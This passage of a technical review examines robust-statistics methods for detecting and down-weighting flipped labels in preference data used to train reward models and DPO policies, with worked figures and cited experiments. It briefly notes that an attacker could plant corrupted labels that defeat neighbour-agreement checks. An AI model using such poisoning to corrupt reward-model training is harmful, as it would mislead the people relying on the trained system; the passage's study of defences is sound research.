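| Robust LOWESS | 84.4 | 36.0 | 10.4 |

Robust LOWESS has the smallest typical errors but the largest root mean squared error, a measure dominated by large errors. Shulman attributes this to the residual weights, which discount genuine periods of high energy use and so make the fitted curve too low. The density-weighted method avoids this problem, but its error barely differs from that of LOWESS without robust weights. It had the lower error in three of the five splits, and the average gap of 0.3 is small compared with the standard deviation of about 1.6 between splits.

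In a further test, Shulman added noise to the training responses and scored predictions against the clean ones. With skewed noise, the average absolute bias was 19.7 for robust LOWESS and 0.26 for the density-weighted method, and the root mean squared errors were 85.2 and 78.4. With symmetric noise, the biases were 11.3 and 0.58. These figures are weaker evidence for density weights than they look, because Shulman centred all the noise to average zero. The errors therefore largely cancelled within each neighbourhood, and plain LOWESS also stayed stable. Robust LOWESS already had an error of 84.4 before Shulman added noise, so much of its bias probably comes from the skew of the original data. The test shows that the density-weighted method did little harm, but not that the weights removed outliers that would otherwise have spoiled the fit.

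### What the density-weighted fit estimates

Ordinary local regression estimates the conditional mean, the average response among cases with given features. Density weights change this target. A response $v$ turns up with frequency $f(v \mid x)$ and then receives the weight $f(v \mid x)$, so its total contribution is proportional to the square of the density. Shulman shows that with a perfect density estimate and a shrinking neighbourhood, the fit approaches

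$$\mu'(x) = \frac{\int v\, f(v \mid x)^2\, dv}{\int f(v \mid x)^2\, dv}.$$

If the responses are symmetric around their mean, the fit approaches that mean. If they are skewed, it shifts toward the values where responses are densest. For an exponential distribution, which has many small values and a long tail of large ones, the squared density is also exponential but falls twice as fast, so the fit approaches half the true mean. More data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

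Simulations agree with the formula. Shulman generated samples of 50 to 2,000 observations around a known curve, 50 times for each sample size and each of six response distributions. With normal responses, every method approached the true curve. With exponential, gamma, log-normal and Weibull responses, plain LOWESS kept improving as samples grew, while the density-weighted method's error levelled off near its predicted value. The formula predicts that the density-weighted estimates for these four distributions will approach 50, 75, 83 and 78% of the true mean, respectively. In samples of up to 150, the density-weighted method still had lower errors than robust LOWESS for every distribution except a symmetric one with two peaks.

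The same squaring also reduces the weight given to minority responses. Suppose that among cases with the same features, 90% of responses lie around one value and 10% lie around a distant value with the same spread. Squaring the shares gives 0.81 and 0.01, so the smaller group's share of the total weight falls from 10% to 1.2%. A group of 30% would fall to about 16%. This reduction is appropriate if the smaller group consists of errors, but not if it resembles the galaxies in the sky survey.

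In theory, density weights should have pulled the predictions down on the energy data, where errors are strongly skewed, but the measured bias was close to zero. Shulman suggests that zero-mean noise is less harmful than a truly skewed response. That accounts for the added noise, but not for the skew that was already present. More likely, the density weights hardly varied in that experiment, probably because of the number of features.

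### Comparing the data with a model

Weighted likelihood also begins with a kernel density estimate, but compares it with the density a model predicts. *Efficiency Versus Robustness* (Lindsay, 1994) developed much of the underlying theory. *Minimum Disparity Estimation for Continuous Models* (Basu and Lindsay, 1994) extended the approach to continuous data, and *Weighted likelihood equations with bootstrap root search* (Markatou, Basu and Lindsay, 1998) developed a version that gives each observation a weight. The method applies to any data with a model for its distribution. *Robust Estimation for Linear Panel Data Models* (2020) applies it to regression residuals, using an estimate of their density.

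Let $m(r;\theta)$ be the model's density for a residual $r$, such as a normal curve whose centre and spread are the unknown parameters $\theta$. Estimate the density of the actual residuals with a kernel $k$ of bandwidth $h$, and call the result $f^*(r)$. Then blur the model with the same kernel:

$$m^*(r;\theta) = \int k(r; t, h)\, m(t;\theta)\, dt.$$

Basu and Lindsay introduced this step. Without it, the smoothing in the density estimate would itself look like a departure from the model. With a normal model and a normal kernel, blurring just adds $h^2$ to the variance. The Pearson residual is the relative gap between the two densities,

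$$\delta(r) = \frac{f^*(r)}{m^*(r;\theta)} - 1,$$

and Agostinelli and Greco (2017), in *Weighted likelihood estimation of multivariate location and scatter*, give the weight as

$$w(r) = \frac{\max\{0,\; A(\delta(r)) + 1\}}{\delta(r) + 1}.$$

The function $A$ limits the effect of large Pearson residuals, much as $\psi$ limits the effect of large ordinary residuals in an M-estimator. Setting $A(\delta) = \delta$ makes every weight one and gives the ordinary maximum likelihood estimate. A common alternative, $A(\delta) = 2(\sqrt{\delta+1} - 1)$, comes from the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of two densities. If the data are $q$ times as dense as the model predicts, the Hellinger weight is $(2\sqrt q - 1)/q$, which is 1 at $q = 1$, 0.75 at $q = 4$, and 0.19 at $q = 100$. The weight also falls when data are scarcer than predicted, and reaches zero at a quarter of the predicted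 density.

The estimate solves $\sum_i w(r_i)\, s(r_i;\theta) = 0$, where $s$ is the derivative of $\log m$ with respect to the parameters. For the centre of a normal curve, the solution is a weighted mean. The weights depend on the parameters, so the fit again needs iterative reweighting, and it can have several solutions. (A related method, density power divergence, uses the model's own density as the weight and needs no kernel estimate.)

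A lone outlier also counts as more common than predicted, because the model assigns almost no probability that far out. With a standard normal model and a bandwidth of 0.3, a single residual at 5 among 100 gets a Hellinger weight of about 0.03. Tail observations that do come from the model keep more weight than under the biweight, which gives a residual of three scale units a weight of 0.35 in every dataset. The Hellinger weight stays close to one at that distance if the number of residuals there matches the model.

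Majumder, Biswas and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Inference Based on a New Weighted Likelihood Approach*, describe this as down-weighting only when necessary. When the model is correct, the estimate is as precise as maximum likelihood in large samples. Agostinelli and Greco also state that the weights approach one at all values at once, which is too strong for a normal model. Agostinelli, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Likelihood Approach Based on Statistical Data Depths*, point out that outside the range of the data the density estimate is close to zero while the model's density is still positive. The ratio of the two is therefore unreliable in the far tails at any sample size.

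The Hellinger estimator minimises the distance between the blurred densities directly, and the weights are a simpler version of the same idea. Basu and Lindsay tested the estimator on 50 samples of 50 standard normal values. They replaced five values in each sample with 3, which moved the average maximum likelihood estimate from 0 to 0.31. The Hellinger estimate moved to 0.11 with a bandwidth of 0.1, to 0.21 with 0.5 and to 0.26 with 0.9.

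Basu and Lindsay also ran Huber's estimator on the same samples. A Huber cutoff of 0.9 and a Hellinger bandwidth of 0.2 both gave a bias of about 0.15. On clean data, the standard deviation was 0.162 for Huber's estimate, 0.147 for the Hellinger estimate and 0.144 for maximum likelihood. On the contaminated samples, Huber's estimator was slightly more precise than the Hellinger estimator. When they moved the contaminating value outward from 3, its effect on the Hellinger estimate had practically vanished by 7. The estimator's influence function does not show this, because for the normal mean it is the same as for maximum likelihood.

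### A cluster of bad residuals

Suppose that 90% of residuals follow a standard normal distribution, and that the other 10% are errors clustered around 5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Estimate the density with normal bumps and a bandwidth of 0.3, and take the standard normal as the model. In a large sample, the densities and weights are:

| Residual | Estimated density | Density predicted by the blurred model | Hellinger weight | Biweight weight |
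|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.344 | 0.382 | 0.997 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 0.061 | 0.997 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.111 | 0.000004 | 0.012 | 0 |

If the estimated density itself is the weight, a bad residual at 5 gets twice the weight of a good one at 2, because the bad residuals form a small but tight cluster and raise one another's density. The cluster's share of the total weight still falls from 10% to about 4%, because most good residuals lie near zero, where the density is highest. But the errors get more weight than many correct observations, and a procedure that discarded the lowest-density cases would remove good residuals and leave the cluster intact.

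The Pearson residual at 5 is about 27,700, and the Hellinger weight is close to 0.01. Here the tightness of the cluster lowers its weight. The biweight also removes the cluster, since 5 lies beyond its cutoff, but it reduces the weight of good residuals at 2 by a third.

These weights assume that the model already describes the good residuals. A normal curve fitted to all the data by maximum likelihood has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.78. Under that curve, a residual of 5 is not very surprising, and the cluster's weight is 0.51. Refitting with the new weights moves the curve toward the good residuals, so the cluster's weight falls with each round. The weight also depends on the cluster's position. If the cluster were at 2.5 instead of 5, its Hellinger weight under the standard normal model would be 0.65, and good residuals near 2.5 would get the same reduced weight as the errors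 around them.

The bandwidth affects the two rules in opposite ways:

| Bandwidth | Estimated density at 5 | Estimated density at 2 | Hellinger weight at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.178 | 0.049 | 0.006 |
| 0.3 | 0.111 | 0.055 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.094 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.046 | 0.101 | 0.99 |

Increasing the bandwidth from 0.3 to 1 spreads the cluster out, so its raw density is no longer higher than that of a good residual at 2. The same change raises the cluster's Hellinger weight almost twentyfold, because the blurred model now extends to 5. At a bandwidth of 3, the blurred data and the blurred model are nearly alike, and weighted likelihood barely differs from maximum likelihood. A developer who tuned the bandwidth for one weighting rule and then switched to the other could easily make matters worse.

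Majumder and colleagues don't need a bandwidth because they compare cumulative shares, the fractions of observations beyond a given value, instead of densities. One of their examples counts how many daughters of each of 34 male fruit flies carried a lethal mutation. Thirty-three males had zero to two such daughters, and one had 91. The maximum likelihood estimate of the mean is 3.06 with the extreme male and 0.394 without him. Their weighted estimate, computed from all 34 males, is 0.395.

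### Many dimensions

As the number of dimensions $d$ grows, the same number of observations $n$ spreads over a far larger space. With the best bandwidth, Chen's error formula gives a mean squared error proportional to $n^{-4/(d+4)}$. (Chen prints the exponent as $-2/(d+4)$, which is the rate for the square root of that error.) Halving the root-mean-square error takes about six times as much data in one dimension, 128 times as much in ten, and 4.5 quadrillion times as much in 100.

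Nguyen, Lacour and Rivoirard (2021), in *Adaptive greedy algorithm for moderately large dimensions in kernel conditional density estimation*, tested their estimator on simulated data in which every feature mattered. Even with 100,000 observations, it performed poorly above five dimensions, and they believe all classical kernel methods have the same difficulty.

Biroli and Mézard (2024), in *Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions*, studied density estimates when the number of dimensions grows along with the logarithm of the sample size. Below a critical bandwidth, a few of the nearest observations supply almost the entire estimate, so it changes greatly from one sample to the next. The best bandwidth was below this critical value in the cases they analysed. One practical example they give is 10,000 images of 500 dimensions, where the logarithm of the sample size divided by the dimension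 is 0.018. The ratio is similar for preference data. DeBERTa-v3-base, the smaller of the two reward models in Wu's experiments, represents text with vectors of 768 numbers, so the ratio for the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF is 0.016.

Shulman's weights depend on the density of the features, so this problem affects them directly. With enough features, every observation is isolated, its own bump dominates its density estimate, and all the weights approach the same maximum. The energy experiment used eight features and neighbourhoods of 35 to 119 observations. If those features were independent and normal, then under a standard bandwidth rule the observation's own bump would make up more than nine tenths of a typical density estimate. Real features are correlated, which weakens the effect, but the effect would explain why the results were so close to those of plain LOWESS and why the predicted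 bias did not appear.

In the later paper *Generalized Local Polynomial Regression with Decomposed Context-Aware Kernels*, Shulman (2026) recommends computing the density from a few chosen features. On California house prices with four features, density weights lowered the root mean squared error from 0.5280 to 0.5267. In a version of the model that also weighted observations by geographic distance, they lowered it from 0.5060 to 0.4993. Both reductions are smaller than the standard deviation across random splits.

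*Sparse Variable Sharpening in High-Dimensional Kernel Density Estimation* (2026) lists several other remedies that also simplify the problem before estimating the density, including selecting a small subset of variables, splitting the estimate into one-dimensional parts, and projecting the data onto fewer dimensions. Each works only if the discarded information doesn't matter. For density weights, someone therefore has to decide which features make two cases similar before using the data to identify unusual responses.

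Weighted likelihood is easier to apply when the model predicts a single number, because the residual is one-dimensional however many features the model uses. Estimating the density becomes difficult again when the data themselves have many dimensions. Agostinelli and Greco knew of only one method in R that could compute kernel estimates in more than three dimensions, and it handled at most six. They therefore reduce each observation to its squared distance from a robust centre and compare the density of those distances with the density a normal model implies. Agostinelli and colleagues replace density with statistical depth, a measure of how central a point is.

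Reducing observations to their distances from the centre discards their directions. A hundred observations packed tightly together therefore get the same weights as a hundred scattered in every direction at the same distance from the centre, because both sets produce the same density of distances.

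## What residuals and densities mean for a two-way choice

A preference label records which response the annotator preferred, but not by how much. So no label can lie far from the rest, the way 9.0 did among the five measurements. Preference pairs still have residuals and densities, but these behave differently than in ordinary regression.

### The residual of a label

Count the reported label as an observed value of 1. The model's probability of that label is $\sigma(m)$, so the residual is $1-\sigma(m)$, which always lies between 0 and 1. To see how it enters training, suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y) = \theta\cdot\varphi(x,y)$, as in the last layer of a typical reward model. The margin is then $\theta\cdot d$, where $d = \varphi(x,y_w) - \varphi(x,y_l)$ is the feature difference between the two responses, and the gradient of the loss is

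$$\nabla_\theta L = -\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,d.$$

Each pair moves the weights along its feature difference $d$, scaled by its residual. The formula for DPO is the same, except that $d$ becomes $\beta$ times the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities.

At a margin of −1.2 the residual is 0.77, at −4 it is 0.982, and at −10 it is 0.99995. The pull levels off at its maximum, as it does under Huber's loss. The Bradley-Terry loss therefore has a bounded response to the margin but is not redescending, so a label to which the model assigns almost no probability still has close to the maximum pull.

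A large residual is also weaker evidence of a mistake than it would be in ordinary regression. If 70% of people prefer one response and the model predicts this exactly, every correctly recorded label from the other 30% has a residual of 0.7. If random errors flip 10% of labels, only about 21% of the labels with a residual of 0.7 are flips, compared with about 84% of those with a residual of 0.98.

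These figures assume a model that has learned the true preferences, which a model trained on noisy labels hasn't. In Wu's experiments, the correlation between score and response length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half the labels swapped. A model that scores longer answers higher tends to give larger residuals to correct labels that favour the shorter answer.

### Pairs with unusual features

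Although the residual has an upper limit, a single flipped label can greatly change the fitted weight because the feature difference has no limit. Suppose a model has a single feature and is fitted to 100 pairs whose responses differ by one unit of it. In 80 of them, the response labelled as better has more of the feature, so the fitted weight is $\log(80/20) = 1.39$. Adding one flipped pair with the same difference lowers the weight to 1.34. If the responses in that pair differ by 20 units, the weight falls to 0.41, and at 50 units it falls to 0.008. With a correct label, the same pair would leave the weight at 1.39, because its residual would be practically zero.

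Language models usually rescale their last-layer activations, so differences this extreme are unlikely in a reward model, but the principle is well known from logistic regression. Kalogridis (2023), in *Robust and Adaptive Functional Logistic Regression*, warns that a high-leverage input with a misclassified response can significantly distort the likelihood and the estimates derived from it. An earlier remedy dealt with outlying inputs before the regression, but it was only partially effective because it left the misclassified responses in place. Kalogridis instead replaces the likelihood with density power divergence, which has a redescending influence function.

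### A flip reverses the feature difference

Flipping a label exchanges $y_w$ and $y_l$, so $d$ becomes $-d$. The prompt and the two responses stay the same. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), which studies preferences between recorded movements of simulated robots, describes the flipped label's gradient as the original gradient reversed and rescaled by a factor $\gamma$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this factor is $e^m$, where $m$ is the margin with the correct label.

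Flipping the label doesn't change any measurement that treats the two responses alike. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), which uses interpretability to characterise preference data, measures how often groups of features are active in the chosen and rejected responses, then computes both the sum of the two frequencies and the chosen frequency minus the rejected one. A flip leaves the sum unchanged and reverses the sign of the difference. A flip may therefore be detectable from the density of the signed difference, but not from the density of the unlabelled pair.

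The table covers six pairs of responses with two features, usefulness and caution. In the first five pairs, one response is about two units more useful and about equally cautious. The annotator preferred the more useful response in all five, but the fifth label is flipped. In the sixth pair, the responses are about equally useful, and the label correctly favours the more cautious one. The densities use normal bumps with a bandwidth of 0.5 and leave out each pair's own bump. The density of the unlabelled pair is the sum of the densities at $d$ and $-d$, since the pair could have been recorded either way round.

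| Pair | Chosen minus rejected | Density of unlabelled pair | Density of signed difference | Signed as a share of unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.0, 0.3) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| 2 | (1.8, −0.2) | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| 3 | (2.2, 0.1) | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| 4 | (1.9, 0.4) | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| 5, flipped | (−2.0, −0.1) | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 6, rare but correct | (0.2, 3.0) | 0.00 | 0.00 | No similar pairs |

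The flipped pair has the highest unlabelled density of all, so weights based on that density would favour it. The density of its signed difference is practically zero, but so is that of the rare correct pair. Only the last column separates them. Pair 5 has similar pairs and they all contradict it, while pair 6 has none. (A normal bump never quite reaches zero, so software would still return a share for pair 6. It would be 0.97, based on bump heights of a few billionths.)

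Signed differences help only if preferred responses tend to differ from rejected ones in a consistent direction. If the longer answer is better for half of the prompts and the shorter one for the other half, correct labels produce length differences in both directions, and the density at $d$ is no higher than at $-d$. The comparison must therefore also account for the prompt, which adds many dimensions.

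In real embeddings, the direction between rejected and chosen responses separates the two only weakly. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) compared language models' internal activations on chosen and rejected responses. The two clusters mostly overlapped but had distinct centres, and randomly permuting the labels made the centres coincide. They report standardised gaps between the centres of 2.63 to 3.75, which they call very substantial. Along a single direction, a gap of 2.63 would let a linear classifier get about 90% of responses right. Their linear classifiers reached a little over 75% on Nectar, a preference dataset, and about 60% on HH-RLHF, so accuracy seems a better guide than the gap to how much a single label reveals.

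The separation also depends on whose preferences the data contain. On PRISM, which covers diverse populations, a pretrained model showed distinct centres, but the gap between them was much smaller or absent in the aligned version of the same model. Density weights computed from an aligned model's embeddings may therefore be poor at detecting flips in those preferences.

Similar embeddings also don't always mean similar preferences. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) describes hard cases with three statements. The second shares the first's stance but not its wording, while the third shares its wording but takes the opposite stance. Ordinary embedding similarity reflects both wording and stance, so the first statement can end up closer to the third than to the second. With labels for each topic, one can find the few dimensions that carry the stance and discard the rest.

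### Weighting by agreement among similar pairs

The last column of the table is the conditional density of a two-way label. When the response is binary, the bump that Shulman's estimator places on each response value reduces to a match or a mismatch. For a pair with features $v$ and label $z$, the estimate becomes

$$\hat p(z \mid v) = \frac{\sum_\ell K(v - v_\ell)\,\mathbf{1}[z_\ell = z]}{\sum_\ell K(v - v_\ell)},$$

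which is the share of similar pairs with the same label, with the most similar pairs counting most. Since the two responses have no natural order, someone first has to decide which response in one pair corresponds to which in the other.

*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) traces the use of this idea in classification to a 1972 rule by Wilson, which flags a case when most of its $k$ nearest neighbours have a different label. In 1976 Tomek extended the rule by repeating it for increasing values of $k$. The choice of $k$ affects which labels the rule flags, much as the choice of bandwidth would. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025) scores each label by its share among the most similar cases in a small auxiliary dataset and replaces the lowest-scoring labels where another label is common enough.

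Using the share as a training weight changes what the model learns, even when every label is honest. Suppose that among many similar pairs a share $p$ of labels favours response A. Each of those labels gets weight $p$, and each label for response B gets weight $1-p$. If $q$ is the model's probability for A, the weighted loss is

$$-p^2 \log q - (1-p)^2 \log(1-q),$$

and it is lowest at

$$q = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}, \qquad \log\frac{q}{1-q} = 2\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

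If the true split is 70/30, weighting each label by its share gives the majority $0.49/(0.49+0.09)$ of the total weight, so the model learns a split of 84.5/15.5. This doubles the log-odds, which are the difference in scores in the Bradley-Terry model, from 0.85 to 1.69. Recomputing the shares from the reweighted data and weighting again would give 96.7/3.3.

When the labels reflect honest disagreement, this weighting distorts it. People who prefer B supply 30% of the labels but receive 15.5% of the total weight, and a group that supplies 5% receives 0.3%. The model still ranks A above B, as the majority does, but the preference it learns is much closer to unanimous than the labels are.

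The same doubling can be useful if some labels are randomly flipped, because the flips pull each share toward one half and doubling the log-odds pushes it away again. The table shows the share the model learns for the more popular response after density weighting.

| True share | No flips | 10% flipped | 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84.5% | 79.0% | 69.2% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 84.5% |
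| 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 90.0% |

When a quarter of the labels are flipped, the correction is about right for close choices but much too small for near-unanimous ones. With fewer flips, it exaggerates the preference in close choices.

With exact shares and a sufficiently flexible reward model, though, density weights would only double every score. Doubling the scores has the same effect on the policy as halving $\beta$, the penalty for drifting from the reference model. In DPO, the weights would also act like a halved $\beta$. Any further benefit has to come from how the weights interact with limited data or a limited model.

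In practice the shares would be inexact, and the doubling uneven. An isolated pair whose density estimate includes its own bump has a share of one, so a region full of isolated pairs would see no doubling at all. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show why this could matter. Score differences add up across comparisons, so when some probabilities are near 0 or 1, a slight change in one can greatly change the prediction for another pair. Suppose A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 2% of the time, which implies that A beats C 67% of the time. Doubling the log-odds of only the first comparison raises its probability from 0.99 to 0.9999, and the prediction for A over C jumps to 99.5%. (Xu and Kankanhalli use almost the same numbers in an example but print 0.96 for the result. Their formula gives 0.995.)

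### Correcting for a known flip rate

There is a way to use the share of similar cases without exaggerating honest preferences. Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, weight each example by the true probability of its label divided by the probability of seeing that label in the noisy data. Let $\tilde p(z\mid v)$ be the noisy probability and $\rho_z$ the chance that a true label $z$ gets flipped. For two classes, the weight is

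$$w(v,z) = \frac{\tilde p(z \mid v) - \rho_{-z}}{(1-\rho_{+1}-\rho_{-1})\,\tilde p(z \mid v)},$$

where $-z$ is the opposite label. The numerator removes the share of labels that would read $z$ through error alone.

Liu and Tao did not study preference pairs, but their formula is easy to apply to them. If software puts the two responses in random order, both flip rates equal $\varepsilon$. With 10% of labels flipped, a true 70/30 split appears as 66/34. Weights of 1.06 for the common label and 0.88 for the other restore the 70/30 split exactly. With no flips, every weight is one, whereas weighting by the raw share would give 84.5/15.5. The difference between the two methods is therefore largest when the labels are clean.

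The method's two main assumptions are that the chance of a flip can depend only on the example's true label, and that the two flip rates add up to less than one. Real annotators probably violate the first, since they make more mistakes on pairs that are hard to read or closely matched.

Computing the weights also requires the flip rates. Liu and Tao estimate them from the lowest noisy probability of each label anywhere in the data, which works if the true label is certain for some inputs. Preference data may contain no such pairs. If the strongest agreement is 95/5 and 10% of labels are flipped, the lowest observed share is 14%, so the estimated flip rate is four points too high because it includes genuine disagreement. The resulting weights turn a true 70/30 split into about 72/28.

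Liu and Tao propose estimating $\tilde p(z\mid v)$ by combining kernel density estimates through Bayes' rule, and prove that the resulting classifier approaches the best available one as data accumulate. They add that this method requires few dimensions and a large sample, and that estimating the ratio of two densities directly is preferable in practice. In line with this, they used kernel densities only on simulated data with two features and 1,000 points, where true flip rates of 10% and 30% were estimated at 12.5% and 32.5% on average. They used density ratios for simulated data with 20 features and for six benchmark datasets with 5 to 20 features. On the benchmarks, with flip rates estimated from the data, weighting raised average accuracy by 0.7 to 1.4 points, depending on the classifier.

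Reward-model embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. If every pair is isolated and its own bump dominates the density estimate, the estimated probability of the opposite label is practically zero. The estimated flip rates are also practically zero, every weight is practically one, and the method reduces to ordinary training.

### Tests on reward-model embeddings

No published experiment seems to have weighted preference pairs by a kernel density estimate computed from reward-model embeddings. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, where they measured how well several scores detect flipped labels. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer response. In another set of 15,000, they flipped 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic response.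 They then trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on each set.

Two of the scores measure how unusual a pair is. Min and colleagues joined the model's activations for the chosen and rejected responses, in that order, into one vector and measured its distance from a separate validation set with unbiased labels. One score is the distance to the $k$-th nearest validation pair, which is large where density is low. The other, the Mahalanobis distance, is the distance from the validation set's mean, scaled by its covariance. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random flipped pair scores higher than a random unflipped one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

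| Score | Length bias | Sycophancy bias |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.582 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Influence on validation loss | 0.800 | 0.711 |

The distances were barely better than guessing, even though Min and colleagues chose the layer and the value of $k$ that gave the highest AUC on the known flips. The confidence score, which ranks pairs exactly as the Bradley-Terry residual does, was only slightly better. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training pair raises the loss on the validation set, did far better. They use the gradient, which contains the signed difference $d$, so flipping a label reverses the sign of the pair's influence.

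The results are probably weak because the activations mostly reflect what a conversation is about. Flipping a label swaps the two halves of the joined vector, which moves it by $\sqrt2$ times the distance between the two responses. If responses to the same prompt lie close together and responses to different prompts lie far apart, a flipped pair stays near its old position. Similarly, when Galatolo and Beloucif averaged activations over the prompt as well as the response, they could no longer distinguish the chosen and rejected clusters.

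The test is somewhat unfair to the distances. HH-RLHF already contains errors, and human reviewers judged 13 of 100 randomly chosen original labels to be wrong. When a score correctly flags such a label, the test counts it as a false alarm. The experiment also measured distances to a validation set rather than to other training pairs, so it doesn't measure agreement among neighbours. But in a second experiment, Min and colleagues used the scores to adjust the priorities of a simulated non-expert labeller toward those of an expert. Both distances reduced the labeller's agreement with the expert, while influence functions increased it.

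Unusual features can be more informative when the corruption changes the responses themselves. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested detectors on planted image pairs whose labels were not flipped. Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.808 on the chosen image alone but only 0.529 on the difference between the two images.

Pan and colleagues come closer to weighting by agreement among neighbours, although they train on labels for single responses, not pairs. Their method, SelectiveRM, trains a small network on embeddings from an existing reward model to predict the labels. In each round it matches labels to predictions so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The mismatch for each match is the squared distance between the two embeddings plus the disagreement between label and prediction. The method matches only a set share of the data and ignores the rest in that round. A label that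 contradicts the predictions for similar responses would add a large mismatch, so it tends to be left out.

The experiments used three datasets with flipped training labels and measured the squared error on clean test labels, with and without the embedding distance in the cost.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Partial matching, no embedding distance | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.065 | 0.063 |
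| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.109 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

Leaving out labels that fit the predictions badly produced 84 to 90% of the improvement, even without using the embedding distance. Adding similarity between responses helped further on all three datasets. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on clean labels being more consistent with their neighbours than noisy ones, which an attacker could make false.

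Results from other fields also favour comparing labels with predictions. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) tested detectors on images and tables, and a classifier's margin for the recorded label gave the best results in most scenarios. The best version averaged predictions on the classifier's own training data. This is a little surprising, because a classifier's predictions tend to match the labels it was trained on. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* rules out such predictions for that reason.

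## Losses weighted by the model's own probability of a label

A loss can weight each label by the probability the model assigns to it, so that low-probability labels have little influence. The idea comes from density power divergence, which Basu, Harris and colleagues (1998) introduced in *Robust and efficient estimation by minimising a density power divergence*. Hölder-DPO, a variant of DPO, applies the idea most directly to preference pairs, and also estimates how many labels are wrong and which ones.

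### A weight and a correction

Maximum likelihood looks for the parameters $\theta$ at which the derivatives of $\log f_\theta(x_i)$ sum to zero, where $f_\theta$ is the model's density. Density power divergence multiplies each derivative by the density raised to a power $\gamma$, then subtracts a second term. In the form given by Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *Density Power Downweighting and Robust Inference*, the estimate solves

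$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f_\theta(x_i)^\gamma\,\nabla\log f_\theta(x_i)\;-\;\int f_\theta(x)^{1+\gamma}\,\nabla\log f_\theta(x)\,dx = 0.$$

At power 0, every weight is one and the second term vanishes, which leaves maximum likelihood. At power 1, the method minimises the squared distance between the true density and the model's (Kobayashi, 2025, *A Unified Representation of Density-Power-Based Divergences Reducible to M-Estimation*). Higher powers generally protect better against outliers but give less precise estimates on clean data.

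The second term keeps the estimate correct when the model is correct. For example, consider estimating the variance of normal data with mean 0 and variance 1, using power 0.5. Values near zero get larger weights, so the weighted variance is too small. Fitting that variance narrows the model, which lowers the weights of the outer values further. Without the second term, the estimate converges to 0.5 instead of 1. The second term subtracts the weighted sum's expected value under the model, so the true variance solves the equation.

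Pyne, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Efficient Estimation in Ordinal Response Models using the Density Power Divergence*, apply the method to ordered answers such as customer ratings. The integral becomes a sum over every answer a person could have given. For a two-way choice, let $s=\sigma(m)$ be the model's probability for the recorded label. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

$$L_{\text{exact}}(s) = -(1+\gamma)\,s^\gamma + \gamma\left[s^{1+\gamma} + (1-s)^{1+\gamma}\right].$$

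The bracket has one term for the recorded label and one for the label the annotator didn't give.

### How hard an improbable label pulls

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) introduced Hölder-DPO in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*. Like the other DPO variants, it trains a policy and not a separate reward model. They assume that a share $\epsilon$ of the recorded pairs, below one half, comes from a distribution of flipped labels and the rest from the clean distribution. They call a loss robust if it is redescending, meaning that a flipped label's influence falls to zero as the model's probability $s$ of that label falls to zero.

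The comparison covered DPO and four variants. cDPO assumes that a share $c$ of labels is flipped, and mixes the loss for the recorded label with a little of the loss for the opposite one. rDPO subtracts the opposite loss instead and rescales the result, so that if $c$ is the true flip rate, the loss averaged over random flips equals the loss on clean labels. IPO replaces the logistic loss with the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target. Dr. DPO is based on distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss on the least favourable data within some range, and in effect gives improbable labels less weight. The last column of the table shows the slope of each loss with respect to the margin when a label is extremely improbable.

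| Method | Loss | Pull as $s$ approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log s$ | 1 |
| cDPO | $-(1-c)\log s - c\log(1-s)$ | $1-c$ |
| rDPO | $\dfrac{-(1-c)\log s + c\log(1-s)}{1-2c}$ | $\dfrac{1-c}{1-2c}$ |
| IPO | $\left(\dfrac{m}{\beta}-\dfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$ | Grows without limit |
| Dr. DPO | $-\beta'\log\big(\text{average of } s^{1/\beta'}\big)$ | 0 |

With $c=0.2$, the limit is 0.8 for cDPO and 1.33 for rDPO, so rDPO lets a very improbable label pull harder than plain DPO does. (Fujisawa and colleagues print a minus sign before the second term of cDPO, which would make it a rescaled rDPO.)

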